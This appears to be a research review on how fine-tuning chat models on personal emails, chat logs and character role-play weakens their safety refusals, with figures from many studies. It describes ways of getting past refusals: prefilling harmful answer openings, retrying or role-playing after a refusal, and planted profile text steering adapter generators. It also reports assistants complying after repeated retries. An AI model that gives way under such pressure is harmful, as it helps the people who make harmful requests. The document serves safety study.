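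Harmless training data can also weaken a model's refusals without teaching it how to give harmful answers. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) compared ordinary models with versions pruned to remove weights involved in producing such answers. After LoRA training on Dolly, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average harmfulness score of 0.300, and its pruned version scored 0.036. The gap was smaller for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which scored 0.224 unpruned and 0.153 pruned. Training on Dolly seems mostly to have released an ability that the models already had.

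### A drifting refusal direction

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, fine-tuned three models with rank-8 LoRA adapters on reasoning problems mixed with Alpaca examples. They recalculated the refusal direction during training and compared it with the original by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The direction drifted in all three models, most sharply during the first pass over the data, and the drift was always strong in the layers near the output.

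To test whether the drift mattered, they added a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + α Σ |z − z₀|

Here z is the component of a hidden state along the original refusal direction, and z₀ is its value before training. The sum runs over the layers and the tokens of the training targets, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

In Llama-2-7B, ordinary fine-tuning raised the average attack success rate from 6.1% to 61.2%. With a mild penalty throughout training, the rate rose to only 28.8%, and with a strong penalty only at the start, it rose to 20.5%. Accuracy on the reasoning problems was almost the same in all three cases, so the penalties did not work by preventing the model from learning. The rates are high partly because the tests included prompts designed to trick the model and counted any answer without a stock harmless phrase as a successful attack.

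The mild penalty lowered the rate much less in Llama-3-8B, from 71.3% to 62.7%. Drift probably contributes to the loss of refusals, but more in some models than in others.

Information can remain even when its direction drifts. Cao and colleagues fitted new probes at the end of the template in the weakened versions, and these recovered 0.67 of the original separation, compared with 0.38 for the frozen probes. So some of the apparent loss was information that had moved to a different direction, and some was a real reduction.

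Treating refusal as a single direction is also a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) calculated directions for 11 sets of refusals and found that they differed. Refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of tasks the model could not do. Fine-tuning may therefore weaken some kinds of refusal more than others.

### The first words of an answer

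Refusals may be easy to disturb because safety training mainly changes how an answer begins. Qi and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They also found that the token probabilities of aligned models and their base versions on harmful answers differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases.

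*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) gives three reasons for this concentration. People usually decline at the start of a reply, so the training examples do too. Preference training discourages large departures from the original model, which favours a small change at the beginning. The first words also strongly influence everything that follows.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that a model learns little from the later words of a refusal. Once a reply has begun "I cannot help with", the model already gives a high probability to the rest of the refusal, so those tokens add almost nothing to the training loss. The model gets little practice at stopping a harmful answer already under way, though it may still have the information it needs to stop. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted, partway through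 an answer, the template tokens that open the assistant's turn, and this triggered stronger refusals than checking the request alone.

Harmless training data can disturb the same opening words. An aligned model usually begins a helpful reply with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the answers in many datasets go straight to the content. The model gives those direct openings a low probability, so they produce unusually large gradients. Qi and colleagues suggest that the resulting updates also change how refusals begin. In their experiment, Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of compliance with harmful requests rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in the first ten training steps on Samsum, a set of chat conversations with summaries. After more than 600 steps, it had reached only 25.5%.

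They tested the idea by penalising changes to the model's predictions, strongly for the first five tokens and weakly for the rest. After training on Samsum with this penalty, the model complied with 3.2% of harmful requests, compared with 23.4% after ordinary training. A weak penalty on every token did almost as well, at 3.9%. With openly harmful training data, compliance was 4.6% under the first penalty and 86.2% under the uniformly weak one. Protecting the first words was crucial against harmful data, but a mild limit on all tokens worked nearly as well for harmless data. So the first-words explanation is plausible for harmless fine-tuning but not established.

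### How a modest shift can reverse an answer

A small calculation with invented numbers illustrates why refusals can give way suddenly. Suppose a model can open its reply to a harmful request with either a refusal or a compliant phrase, and gives the refusal a probability p of 0.98. The log-odds of the refusal are

ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln(0.98 / 0.02) ≈ 3.9

If fine-tuning lowers the log-odds by 2, the refusal still has a probability of about 0.87. If it lowers them by 4, the log-odds become about −0.1 and the probability falls to about 0.47. A model that always chooses the more likely opening would refuse in the first case and comply in the second.

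A refusal that starts with a probability of 0.9999 has log-odds of about 9.2, so lowering the log-odds by 4 would still leave its probability above 0.99. This could partly explain why a fine-tuned model complies with some harmful requests and still firmly refuses others. However, Cao and colleagues found that the aligned models' probe scores were a poor predictor of which requests the models would comply with after fine-tuning. The size of the shift probably also varies between requests.

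### What this implies for personal data

On this account, training data can weaken refusals without mentioning any harmful subject. Emails and messages often begin with a short greeting or go straight to the point, and training on them changes the model's predictions at the position where a refusal would begin. The *Panza* assistant's switch to "Hi," is an example.

The claim that such a change spreads from emails to harmful requests is inferred from other datasets, and the maths results are a reason for caution. Solutions to school maths problems also skip the polite opening, yet training on them left refusals almost unchanged in most of the models Cao and colleagues tested. Even in versions that kept their refusals, hidden states at the end of the template moved by a median of 0.84 times the distance between the average harmful and harmless states. A large change at that position is therefore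 not enough to weaken refusals. The change also has to move the states for harmful requests closer to those for harmless ones, and researchers do not yet know which properties of a dataset cause this.

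## How one person's emails, chats and documents become training data

Whoever turns an archive of sent emails into training data has to choose what the model reads as a prompt and what it learns to write, because the emails aren't already divided that way. That choice could affect refusals as much as the subject of the emails does. In the experiment by He and colleagues, rewriting harmless answers as lists made them far more damaging to the model's refusals.

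### Sent emails as answers to instructions

The *Panza* assistant learns from instructions that its owner never gave. Nicolicioiu and colleagues ask a language model to summarise each sent email in one to three sentences, worded as an instruction to someone who has to write the same email. The summary should include the relevant information without copying the text. It becomes the prompt, together with a fixed description of the assistant's role and the owner's name, and the email becomes the target. An invented example shows the format:

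| Part of the example | Text |
|---|---|
| Prompt: fixed role and name | You are an email assistant and write in my style. My name is Ruth Adler. |
| Prompt: instruction from the language model | Write an email to Marek telling him that the boiler part has arrived and asking whether Thursday morning suits him. |
| Target: Ruth's email | Marek, part's here. Thursday a.m. ok? I'm in till 11. R |

If Ruth was answering a message from Marek, the example doesn't include his message. The target also includes the detail that Ruth is at home until 11, which isn't in the instruction. Training still rewards the model for predicting that detail, so some personal details may end up in the adapter's weights.

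The team's role description tells the assistant to reply "Sorry, but I don't get it" if an instruction makes no sense. This rule appears in every training example, but no example shows the assistant declining, because every instruction comes from a real email and every target is an email. The evaluation used only sensible instructions, so it does not show whether the assistant still follows the rule after training.

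The researchers used nine email archives. Four belonged to employees of Enron, an energy company whose business email a US regulator made public. These held 742, 573, 481 and 464 emails. Volunteers donated the other five, which held 669, 301, 210, 166 and 150. The researchers trained on 80% of each archive, so the smallest training set had 120 emails. Six archives were mainly business correspondence and three mixed business with personal emails, so the study is better evidence about office email than about messages to friends and family.

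Each assistant started from one of three chat models: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 or Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct. As chat models, they already had some tendency to refuse requests, which training could weaken, though Mistral's was probably slight.

Very little data was enough to change how the models wrote. For seven of the owners, the team trained models on sets of 25 to 150 emails. With 25 emails, the overlap with the wording of the owner's real emails reached about 90% of its level with the full training set, and it levelled off at 75 to 100. Measured similarity of style levelled off somewhat later. In the small test with acquaintances, models trained on 75 emails produced 8 suspicious emails out of 25, and models trained on the larger sets produced 7. The researchers warn that someone who obtains a few dozen leaked emails could impersonate their author. These results show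 that a small archive can noticeably change a model's behaviour, but they don't show that refusals change at the same rate.

*Panza*'s examples pair varied requests with open-ended answers, but every request is for an email. They therefore share features with both the instruction-style and the task-style data that earlier experiments compared. Fine-tuning on them might weaken refusals only for email requests, because every instruction asks for an email, or the direct answers might weaken refusals for other requests too. The earlier experiments don't show which happens, because none included a dataset with both features.

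### A shared task, then one person's history

OPPU (One PEFT Per User) separates learning a task from learning about a person. PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a family of methods that includes LoRA. For each task, Tan and colleagues set aside the 100 people with the longest histories and trained a task adapter on everyone else's records, which provided, for example, 22,388 examples for predicting product ratings and 3,181 for tagging films. They then merged the task adapter into the model's weights and trained a separate adapter for each of the 100 people on only that person's history.

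Because OPPU merges the task training into the base model, removing a user's adapter restores the merged model, not the original aligned one. If the task training weakened refusals, every user's model would have weaker refusals, and removing the adapter would not restore them.

The per-user adapters learn to produce very short outputs. In the film task, the prompt contains a description, 15 possible tags and instructions to answer with only the tag name. The target is the tag the person chose. Across the four classification tasks, the average target is one or two tokens long. In the three writing tasks, which cover news headlines, titles of scholarly papers and tweets, targets average between 10 and 18 tokens. The average user's history ranges from 56 records for film tags to 960 for product ratings.

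Most of this is very pure task-style data. Like the maths and medical questions that Cao and colleagues tested, it should leave refusals intact in most models, though their results for OLMo-2-13B show that this does not always hold.

Some histories contain no questions or answers. A record of someone's tweets, for example, shows what they wrote but not the text they were rewording. In such cases Tan and colleagues drop the prompt and train the model to predict each token of the person's text from the tokens before it. Notes, reports or diary entries could become training data in the same way. Plain text without a chat template contains no point where an answer begins, so training on it would not directly change the model's predictions of how an answer starts. It could still change them indirectly, because the model uses the same weights at every position.

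OPPU's starting model limits what the method could show about refusals. The paper gives the model as Llama-2-7B, which is Meta's name for the base model, not the chat version with safety training. Tests by Qi, Panda and colleagues showed that such a model refuses few harmful requests even before fine-tuning. A per-user adapter trained on it might therefore comply with most harmful requests even if the training hadn't weakened any refusals.

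The October 2026 study by Geyko and colleagues moved the second OPPU stage onto an iPhone. The researchers prepared the task adapter on a server, because it needs records from many people. They merged it into SmolLM3-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, and compressed the result to 4 bits per weight. On the phone, they trained rank-8 adapters on two of the matrices in each attention layer. For the main measurements, they used five people's histories, with 405, 448, 500, 550 and 987 product reviews, and made three passes over each. The phone processed one example at a time, so a history of 405 reviews took 1,215 steps. On the longest history, a full battery charge ran out after 1,640 of 2,961 steps.

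In each example, the prompt contains one review and up to four similar earlier reviews with the person's ratings. The target is the rating from 1 to 5 that the person gave. For one of the users, the median example was about 530 tokens long, and almost all of that was the prompt. The number of records is therefore a poor measure of how much text a model learns to produce. An average *Panza* email has about 100 tokens, so the 133 training emails from one donor's archive provide about 13,000 tokens of target text, while the 405 ratings provide only 405 digits.

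A company that trains the task adapter on its server could test the merged model's refusals before sending the model out, but it couldn't test how the second stage, which happens on the phone, affects them.

### Adapters written by a second network

A per-user adapter can also be made without training on that user's data. *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called Profile-to-PEFT, or P2P, in which a second network, the hypernetwork, outputs the adapter's weights. The chat model first summarises the person's history, and a search adds the past records most relevant to the current question, two by default. An embedding model turns this profile into a list of numbers, and the hypernetwork turns the list into the matrices A and B for every layer the adapter covers. This takes 0.57 seconds per user, compared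 with 20.44 seconds to train an OPPU adapter in the same tests.

The hypernetwork itself still needs training, on many people's histories. The team splits each history at a point in time and adjusts the hypernetwork to minimise

average over users of L(W + G(earlier records), later records)

where W is the frozen chat model, G(earlier records) is the adapter that the hypernetwork writes from the first part of the history, and L is the ordinary training loss on the second part. The targets are the ratings, tags, titles and longer texts that these people later produced. Once training ends, a new user's history serves only as input.

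In *WASP* (November 2026), Xie, Liao and colleagues replace the summary with the raw records. Their hypernetwork keeps an 8.7 MB state for each person. When a new batch of up to eight records arrives, it updates the state and generates a new adapter without rereading the older records. In tests, it made about 6 updates per person for product reviews and 11 for abstracts of scholarly papers.

The WASP hypernetwork's training loss compares the personalised model with the one it started from:

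ℓₚ + 0.3 × softplus(ℓₚ − ℓ_W)

Here ℓₚ is the loss on a person's answers with the generated adapter, and ℓ_W is the loss without it. Softplus is near zero for very negative inputs and grows as its input becomes positive, so the second term penalises adapters that make the model worse at predicting the person's answers. The comparison covers only the personalisation tasks, so it would not penalise an adapter for also weakening refusals.

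The usual explanation of refusal loss is based on training with the person's own text, so it may not apply to P2P or WASP, where all training happens earlier, on other people's records. Any general loss of refusals could already be present before the new user's first email arrives. Someone with a harmless archive could then receive a weakened model, and removing risky examples from the archive might not help, because the model was never trained on it.

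WASP also includes a stage of ordinary fine-tuning, and the usual account does apply to that stage. Before training the hypernetwork, the researchers trained one shared adapter on ten tasks, using 256,000 examples (counting repeats), and merged it into the model. P2P and WASP both start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with refusals that fine-tuning could weaken.

WASP generates adapters that are much more specific to each user than P2P's. Xie and colleagues compared different users' adapters by cosine similarity, which averaged 0.998 for their own trained version of P2P and 0.572 for WASP. If P2P's shared training weakened refusals, the loss would probably be much the same for everyone, and testing a few users could reveal it. With WASP, one person's result would be a weaker guide to another's. This inference is rough, because small differences in weights can sometimes change an answer.

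P2P retrieves records based on the current question, so the adapter can change from one question to the next. For a harmful request, P2P would retrieve the person's records that most resemble it, and the model would answer with weights generated partly from them. Testing a single saved adapter could miss the effect of those records. P2P's developers also warn that someone could craft a profile that makes the hypernetwork produce a manipulative model. In principle, text planted in a person's archive could affect refusals in the same way, without a training run for the provider to inspect.

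There is no direct evidence for any of this yet. Neither the WASP study nor the main P2P experiments tested refusals. A hypernetwork trained on narrow tasks may not affect them.

### Learning from the user's next message

A saved chat with an assistant contains something that an email archive lacks, the user's reaction to each answer. In March 2026, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, proposed to train on that reaction. Their method has no fixed target text. It takes the conversation so far, x, the model's reply, y, and the user's next message, o. The model then scores its own reply a second time, with the next message added to the prompt as a hint. For each token yᵢ of the reply, the training signal is

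Aᵢ = log p(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens of y) − log p(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens of y)

A positive value makes the token more probable, and a negative value less probable. If the user asks for a more formal version of a work email, words such as "Hey" get strongly negative values, so the model writes more formally next time. If the user changes the subject, the values stay close to zero, so the model learns almost nothing.

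The researchers applied the method to about 14,000 real conversations from many people, which contained roughly 50,000 replies with a follow-up message. For personalisation, they used other language models to simulate users. Qwen3-4B adapted to one simulated user's taste for short, casual answers within about 50 exchanges, and Qwen3-8B learned three preferences one after another across 1,500 exchanges.

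Ordinary fine-tuning on the same real conversations, which trained Qwen3-4B to reproduce the assistant's saved replies, lowered its benchmark scores considerably. Older models had written some of those replies, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. Ordinary fine-tuning would also copy any refusals in the saved replies, whereas learning from users' reactions could train refusals away if users complained about them.

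Whether the method would learn such a complaint as a correction depends on how the model responds to pressure. Suppose that it refuses a harmful request and the user writes "Stop lecturing me and just tell me." With invented numbers, let the refusal's opening words have a probability of 0.95 before the complaint. If the complaint would make the model give in, their probability might fall to 0.60 in the second scoring. The signal is then

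ln(0.60 / 0.95) ≈ −0.46

and training makes the refusal less likely. If the model would stand firm, the probability might be 0.97, which gives a signal of about +0.02 and leaves the refusal almost unchanged.

So the method would weaken refusals mainly in models that already yield to complaints. If a model gave in under pressure in one conversation, training would make that change last, and the model might later comply before anyone had complained. The effect could also compound, because the updated model scores the next round, and a model that is easier to persuade would produce a stronger signal against its next refusal.

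Some complaints about refusals are justified, and a model should learn from them. For example, a user might object when the model declines to explain how to kill a computer process. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot by itself distinguish such feedback from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour, and they warn that repeated interaction could reward answers that violate a developer's policy. They suggest adding principles to the hint for the model to consider when it interprets the user's message, but they did not try this.

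They also did not test refusals. Their benchmarks covered instruction following, writing, maths, coding and general knowledge, and their simulated users had preferences only about style. One user disliked opening praise such as "Good question." Training against polite openings changes the model's predictions where a refusal would begin, so even purely stylistic feedback would be worth testing for its effect on refusals.

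### The methods side by side

| Method | Prompt | Target | Data from one person | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panza | Role, owner's name and an instruction derived from the email | The sent email | 150 to 742 emails, 80% of them for training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 or Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct |
| OPPU | A task question, or nothing for plain text | The person's tag, rating, headline or title, or the plain text itself | 56 to 960 records on average, depending on the task | Llama-2-7B with a merged task adapter |
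| iPhone study | A review and up to four earlier ones with ratings | A rating from 1 to 5 | 405 to 987 records in the main runs | SmolLM3-3B with a merged task adapter |
| P2P | Other people's task questions | Other people's later answers | No training; a summary and two retrieved records as input | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| WASP | Other people's task questions | Other people's answers | No training; raw records as input, in batches of up to eight for continual updates | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a merged task adapter |
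| Learning from follow-ups | The conversation so far | No fixed text; the model rescores its own reply | Up to 1,500 simulated exchanges | Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B |

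## Message logs that contain no refusals

A personal archive rarely contains examples of a model refusing a harmful request. Emails and texts between people contain none. Saved chats with an assistant can contain a few, but the model learns to reproduce these refusals only if the assistant's replies are the training targets.

### Whose words the model learns to write

In the invented examples below, the first two rows come from the same email and the last two from the same chat.

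| Records and target | The model reads | The model learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Emails: the owner's reply | Marek's email asking whether Friday suits | "Can't make Friday, sorry. Monday?" |
| Emails: the owner's reply, from an instruction | "Write an email to Marek turning down Friday and suggesting Monday." | "Can't make Friday, sorry. Monday?" |
| Assistant chat: the assistant's reply | "how do i get wax out of a rug" | Numbered steps with paper towels and an iron |
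| Assistant chat: the owner's next message | The question and the numbered steps | "its wool, is that ok" |

In the second row, the email is a refusal to Marek, but the model is following its instruction by writing it. *Panza* builds its examples this way, so an email in which the owner declines something becomes another example of a model following an instruction.

The assistant's replies are instruction-style data much like Alpaca. Training on them is probably the riskiest of the four choices for refusals, judging by the experiments on Alpaca and Dolly, although Taraghi and colleagues found little average change after training on polished chatbot conversations. It is also the only choice that can teach the model the original assistant's refusals. But someone who wants a model that sounds like them has little reason to choose it, because the model would learn to imitate the assistant's writing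 instead of theirs.

Researchers already train models on users' own messages, but to simulate users so that developers can test assistants on them. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) built such models from 343,951 conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT, which they turned into about 1.05 million training examples. Each example gives the model a short summary of what the user wanted and the conversation so far, and trains it to write the user's next message or, after the assistant's last reply, a marker that ends the conversation. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes fine-tuning on users' messages as the simplest way to build a user simulator.

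When a model is trained to write the user's messages, it reads any refusals in the log but isn't trained to reproduce them. It learns how people react to refusals. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) used a language model to classify 3,046 messages that users sent after an assistant refused a somewhat risky request. Of the non-empty messages, 58% repeated or rephrased the request, and another 20% tried to get around the refusal with tricks such as role-play. A model trained on these messages would be trained to argue with refusals, though nobody seems to have tested whether that affects its own refusals.

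Where the person's messages sit in the chat template may also matter. Naous and colleagues trained their models to write after the template tokens that open a user's turn, whereas a refusal begins after the tokens that open the assistant's turn. Someone who wants an adapter to answer questions as they would has to put their messages in the assistant's turn, so training directly changes what the model writes where a refusal would begin. This is probably riskier than training on the user's turn, but the simulator experiments cannot confirm it. Naous and colleagues started from base models, which fitted users' writing better than chat models did but had no refusal training to lose.

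### How often assistants refuse in public chat logs

Two studies have measured refusals in WildChat and in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a research site where people try out different models. Liu, Zhang and Choi (*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, 2025) drew six samples of 1,000 turns and grouped similar replies to find the refusals. Kireyev used a language model to label English conversations one reply at a time.

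| Collection | How the study found refusals | Share of replies | Number in 600 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Grouping similar replies | Under 1% | Fewer than 6 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Grouping similar replies | About 2.5% | About 15 |
| WildChat, general traffic | Labelling by a model | 1.9% to 5.7%, depending on the assistant | 11 to 34 |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Labelling by a model | 6.3% to 21.8%, depending on the assistant | 38 to 131 |

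The two methods give very different results, partly because it is hard to decide what counts as a refusal. For risky requests to GPT-4o-mini in general WildChat traffic, Kireyev's main labels marked 978 first replies as refusals, while a second classifier marked 339. The main labels also include replies stating that the model lacks an ability. For Llama-13b, a base model with no safety training, 11.8% of replies were counted as refusals, a higher rate than for several of the chat models.

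If 1% of the assistant's replies are refusals, a log with 600 replies contains six. If each refusal is 40 tokens long and every other reply is 300, the refusals make up 240 of the 178,440 target tokens, or about 0.13%. Six refusals might still help if they were responses to harmful requests, since Guo and colleagues used only ten safety examples to restore refusals in a damaged model.

Many of the six refusals would probably concern something other than harmful requests. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) distinguish refusals of requests that a model should not fulfil from refusals of requests that it cannot. The second kind is common when people overestimate what an assistant can do. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) found explicit refusals in 138 of 450 programming conversations (31%) from WildChat, most often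 when the user wanted something other than text. That rate is not typical, because the researchers selected conversations in a way that favoured ones with refusals. A reply explaining that the assistant cannot draw a chart probably teaches a model little about refusing requests for malware.

An average over many users is also a poor guide to one person's log. Kireyev found that refusals were concentrated among risky requests, so a person who mostly asks for recipes and spreadsheet help may have none, while someone who often tests an assistant's limits may have dozens.

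A log with more refusals may be no safer as training data, because the user may have retried a refused request and succeeded. GPT-4 Turbo received the same request in ten conversations in Kireyev's data, refused it nine times and complied once. In a set of risky conversations with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 41% of the messages that followed a refusal were empty, which made the model try again. In a spot check, the model often then wrote what it had just refused to write. Such a log is not benign, because it contains a harmful answer as well as the refusal.

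Filtering the log by user satisfaction could make this worse. Liu and colleagues read replies that users had praised and noticed that people tended to praise the model for not refusing inappropriate requests. Keeping only the praised replies could therefore keep some of the harmful answers.

### Does cooperation spread from harmless requests to harmful ones?

If every example in a log shows a request followed by help, a model could fit the examples by becoming more likely to help with similar tasks, or with anything. The training loss does not favour the narrower change.

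A toy model makes this argument more precise. Let a model's log-odds of complying with a request be

c − h x

where c is its general willingness to help, h is the weight it gives to harm, and x is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. In a log of harmless requests, x is always 0, so training can change only c. If c rises by 2, the log-odds of complying with a harmful request also rise by 2. An example of a refused harmful request would push the other way, by lowering c or raising h.

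The weakness of this argument is that cooperation alone barely pushes c upwards in a chat model, which already helps with almost all harmless requests. If p is the model's current probability of helping with such a request, the training loss for helping is −log p, and it pushes c upwards with a strength of 1 − p. At p = 0.999 the strength is only 0.001, compared with 0.5 for a model that helps half the time. Most of the push therefore has to come from things in the examples that the model does not already do, such as starting an answer without a polite phrase or writing it as a list.

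Results from maths data support this objection. Solved school maths problems contain no refusals either, yet training on them left refusals nearly unchanged in most of the models that Cao and colleagues tested. They also used a harmfulness probe to track how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct processed the request for instructions on robbing a bank. At the end of the template, the request scored 1.02 before fine-tuning, 0.52 after training on Alpaca and 1.01 after training on maths.

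He and colleagues selected subsets of a single dataset, Alpaca. None of the subsets contained stock refusals, yet some weakened the model's refusals far more than others.

The lack of refusals seems to matter mainly because the data then has no examples to counteract a weakening of the model's refusals caused by something else. For that weakening to happen, the answers may need to differ from the model's usual ones, particularly at the start. The requests may also need to resemble harmful ones closely enough for the change to carry over to them. A question about how to remove wax from a rug has the same form as one about how to make a weapon, unlike a math problem about dividing apples.

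This account fits most of the results, but maths training did weaken refusals in a few experiments, so the model and the training recipe must matter too. It is also hard to tell what the account predicts for emails. They open very differently from a chat model's replies, but an instruction to write to Marek about a boiler does not look much like a request for help with a crime.

### Booking-support messages

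The study closest to fine-tuning on a personal message log is *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*. Choudhari and Singh fine-tuned open chat models of up to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 real pairs of booking-support messages. They prepared three versions of the data: one with personal identifiers removed, one that kept them, and one that kept them but swapped the two speakers' roles, so that the model learned to write the other speaker's messages.

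The researchers tested refusals with SORRY-Bench, a public set of requests in 45 categories that range from help with crimes to advice a model may be unqualified to give. Averaged across models, strong refusals fell from 42.6% to single digits after fine-tuning, and the models often complied harmfully instead. The damage was worst when the training data contained identifiers. More than a tenth of the answers from models trained on such data were harmful and also leaked personal information.

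The training also affected unrelated conversations. When asked philosophical questions, the models often brought the subject back to bookings, and those trained on data with identifiers sometimes disclosed the identifiers in their answers.

A fall of more than 30 points is large, especially for models that initially gave strong refusals to fewer than half of the requests. But an average can hide big differences between models, like those Cao and colleagues found.

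It is not clear why identifiers made the loss of refusals worse. One guess is that names and booking numbers are hard to predict, so they produce a high training loss and larger changes to the weights. Another is that learning to write out private details works against the model's earlier safety training. Choudhari and Singh recommend removing identifiers for safety as well as legal reasons. Removing them is harder for someone training an email assistant, who may want the model to link the name Marek to the plumber.

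Swapping the roles, so that the model trained on the customers' side, reduced the leaks somewhat but did not reliably restore refusals. This is limited evidence against the simple argument about cooperation. Customers mostly ask for help, so if the support staff's helpful replies were the whole cause, training on the customers' side should have preserved refusals. The evidence is limited because the swapped version also contained identifiers, and the study did not include a version with swapped roles and no identifiers to separate the two effects.

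Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Collapse*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini on 3,000 examples from TweetSumm, a set of real customer-support conversations. They measured safety with AgentHarm, which tests whether a model will carry out openly malicious tasks with software tools. Scores changed by at most 2% relative to the models before fine-tuning, although the same training weakened the models' protection of private information. This result shows that training on support messages does not always remove most refusals. The models, tests and messages all differed from those of Choudhari and Singh, so comparing the two experiments does not explain why their results differed so much.

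Booking support messages, like those in a personal archive, are real messages between people and include names and other details. This makes the study better evidence about personal correspondence than anything based on Alpaca. However, support messages come from many writers and cover one subject for one purpose, while an archive has one main writer and many subjects. The training set was also much larger than any of the email archives in the *Panza* study. The study shows that training on ordinary correspondence can remove most of a small model's refusals, but it does not establish that training on a few hundred emails from one person would.

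### Whether ordinary declining protects refusals

People do turn down invitations, extra work and requests for money in their messages, often with words such as "Sorry, I can't make it on Friday." If training uses the incoming message as the prompt and the owner's reply as the target, these replies train the model to start some answers with a refusal. That could help preserve refusals of harmful requests, because they open with similar words and the first few words of an answer strongly affect whether the rest is a refusal.

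A little indirect evidence supports this. von Recum and colleagues cite an experiment in which models learned to decline questions beyond their knowledge, and this ability carried over to other tasks. But those tasks also concerned what a model knows, not what it should help with. A model's internal states also differ between refusing on safety grounds and refusing an impossible task. A model could learn to write "I can't make it on Friday" as a statement about a calendar, without connecting it to harm. It might also start refusing harmless requests, which would make it less helpful without making it safer.

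No known study tests this idea directly. The closest evidence is in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* by Cheung and Yang (2026), who trained LoRA adapters on several sets of 1,431 conversations. One set came from EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of conversations about emotional situations. In another, the user was sceptical, blunt and resistant to pressure. The table shows the percentage of 300 harmful requests that each model did not refuse.

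| Model | Before training | Empathetic conversations | Conversations with disagreeable users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.0 | 75.0 | 36.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 59.7 | 88.3 | 43.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 36.7 | 59.0 | 34.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.3 | 89.7 | 51.3 |

Cheung and Yang report that their training data contained no explicit refusals. The disagreeable conversations still made all four models refuse more, while the empathetic ones made three of the four refuse less. Cheung and Yang had chosen disagreeableness after testing ten personality types on Llama-3.1-8B with the same kind of harmful requests, so the large improvement in that model is partly due to this selection. Qwen and SmolLM3 improved by only 4 and 2 points.

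The scoring is another reason for caution, because the test counted an answer as a failure to refuse if it contained none of about 30 stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". A model trained on human conversation might reply "Why would you want to do that?", which gives no help but would count as a failure to refuse. Some of the apparent damage from the empathetic conversations could therefore be a change in wording. When Goel and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini on EmpatheticDialogues, the models' AgentHarm scores changed by at most 2%.

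In a second experiment, Cheung and Yang had GPT-4o make the users' messages more disagreeable and left the assistant's replies unchanged. Models trained on these conversations were generally safer than models trained on versions in which GPT-4o had made the assistant's replies warmer. But the experiment did not include models trained on the original conversations, so the difference could come from the disagreeable messages or from the absence of warmer replies.

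These experiments also differ from a personal archive in who disagrees. The user was difficult and the assistant stayed polite, so the disagreement was in the model's input but not in the replies it was trained to produce. If an adapter were trained on someone's own replies, its training targets would include the messages in which that person declines something. Training two adapters on the same archive, one with those messages and one without them, would directly test whether the messages affect the model's refusals.

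## Adapters that imitate a person's voice or character

Many people who train a model on their own messages want it to sound like them. In *IMPersona* (2025), participants chatted for three minutes with models imitating particular people. The best fine-tuned model, which also had a memory of the person, passed as human in 44% of conversations, compared with 25% for the best model that was only prompted. Training on 500 examples was enough to beat the prompted models. *Who are you?* (2026) cites a similar experiment in which fine-tuning captured everyday chat style better than looking up the person's records did, though the lookup worked better for opinions and preferences. Fine-tuning therefore suits someone who mainly wants the model to sound like them.

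Developers train a chat model to refuse in the voice of a polite AI assistant. Further training that replaces this voice with someone else's may also remove some of the refusals. The experiments closest to this question used well-known characters and friendlier tones.

### Ninety-five characters

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct separately on each of 95 characters from RoleBench, a public role-play dataset. The characters include Gaston from Disney's *Beauty and the Beast* and the physicist Stephen Hawking. Each model learned to use its character's voice to answer general instructions and questions about the character's life. The researchers then gave the models the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public test set, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer explicitly rejected the request. The average refusal rate fell from 98.5% before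 fine-tuning to 74.8% after.

They also trained three models on a smaller group of ten characters, both by updating all the weights and by using rank-32 LoRA adapters. The table shows the average percentage of AdvBench requests the models refused. The last column shows results with SaRFT, their remedy.

| Model and training method | Before training | After ordinary training | After SaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|
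| Llama-3-8B, all weights | 98.5 | 76.4 | 92.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all weights | 99.0 | 88.2 | 98.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B, all weights | 99.4 | 93.1 | 96.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, LoRA | 98.5 | 87.8 | 97.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 99.0 | 89.9 | 98.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B, LoRA | 99.4 | 85.0 | 98.3 |

The LoRA results are the more relevant ones for a personal adapter, and they show losses of 9 to 14 points.

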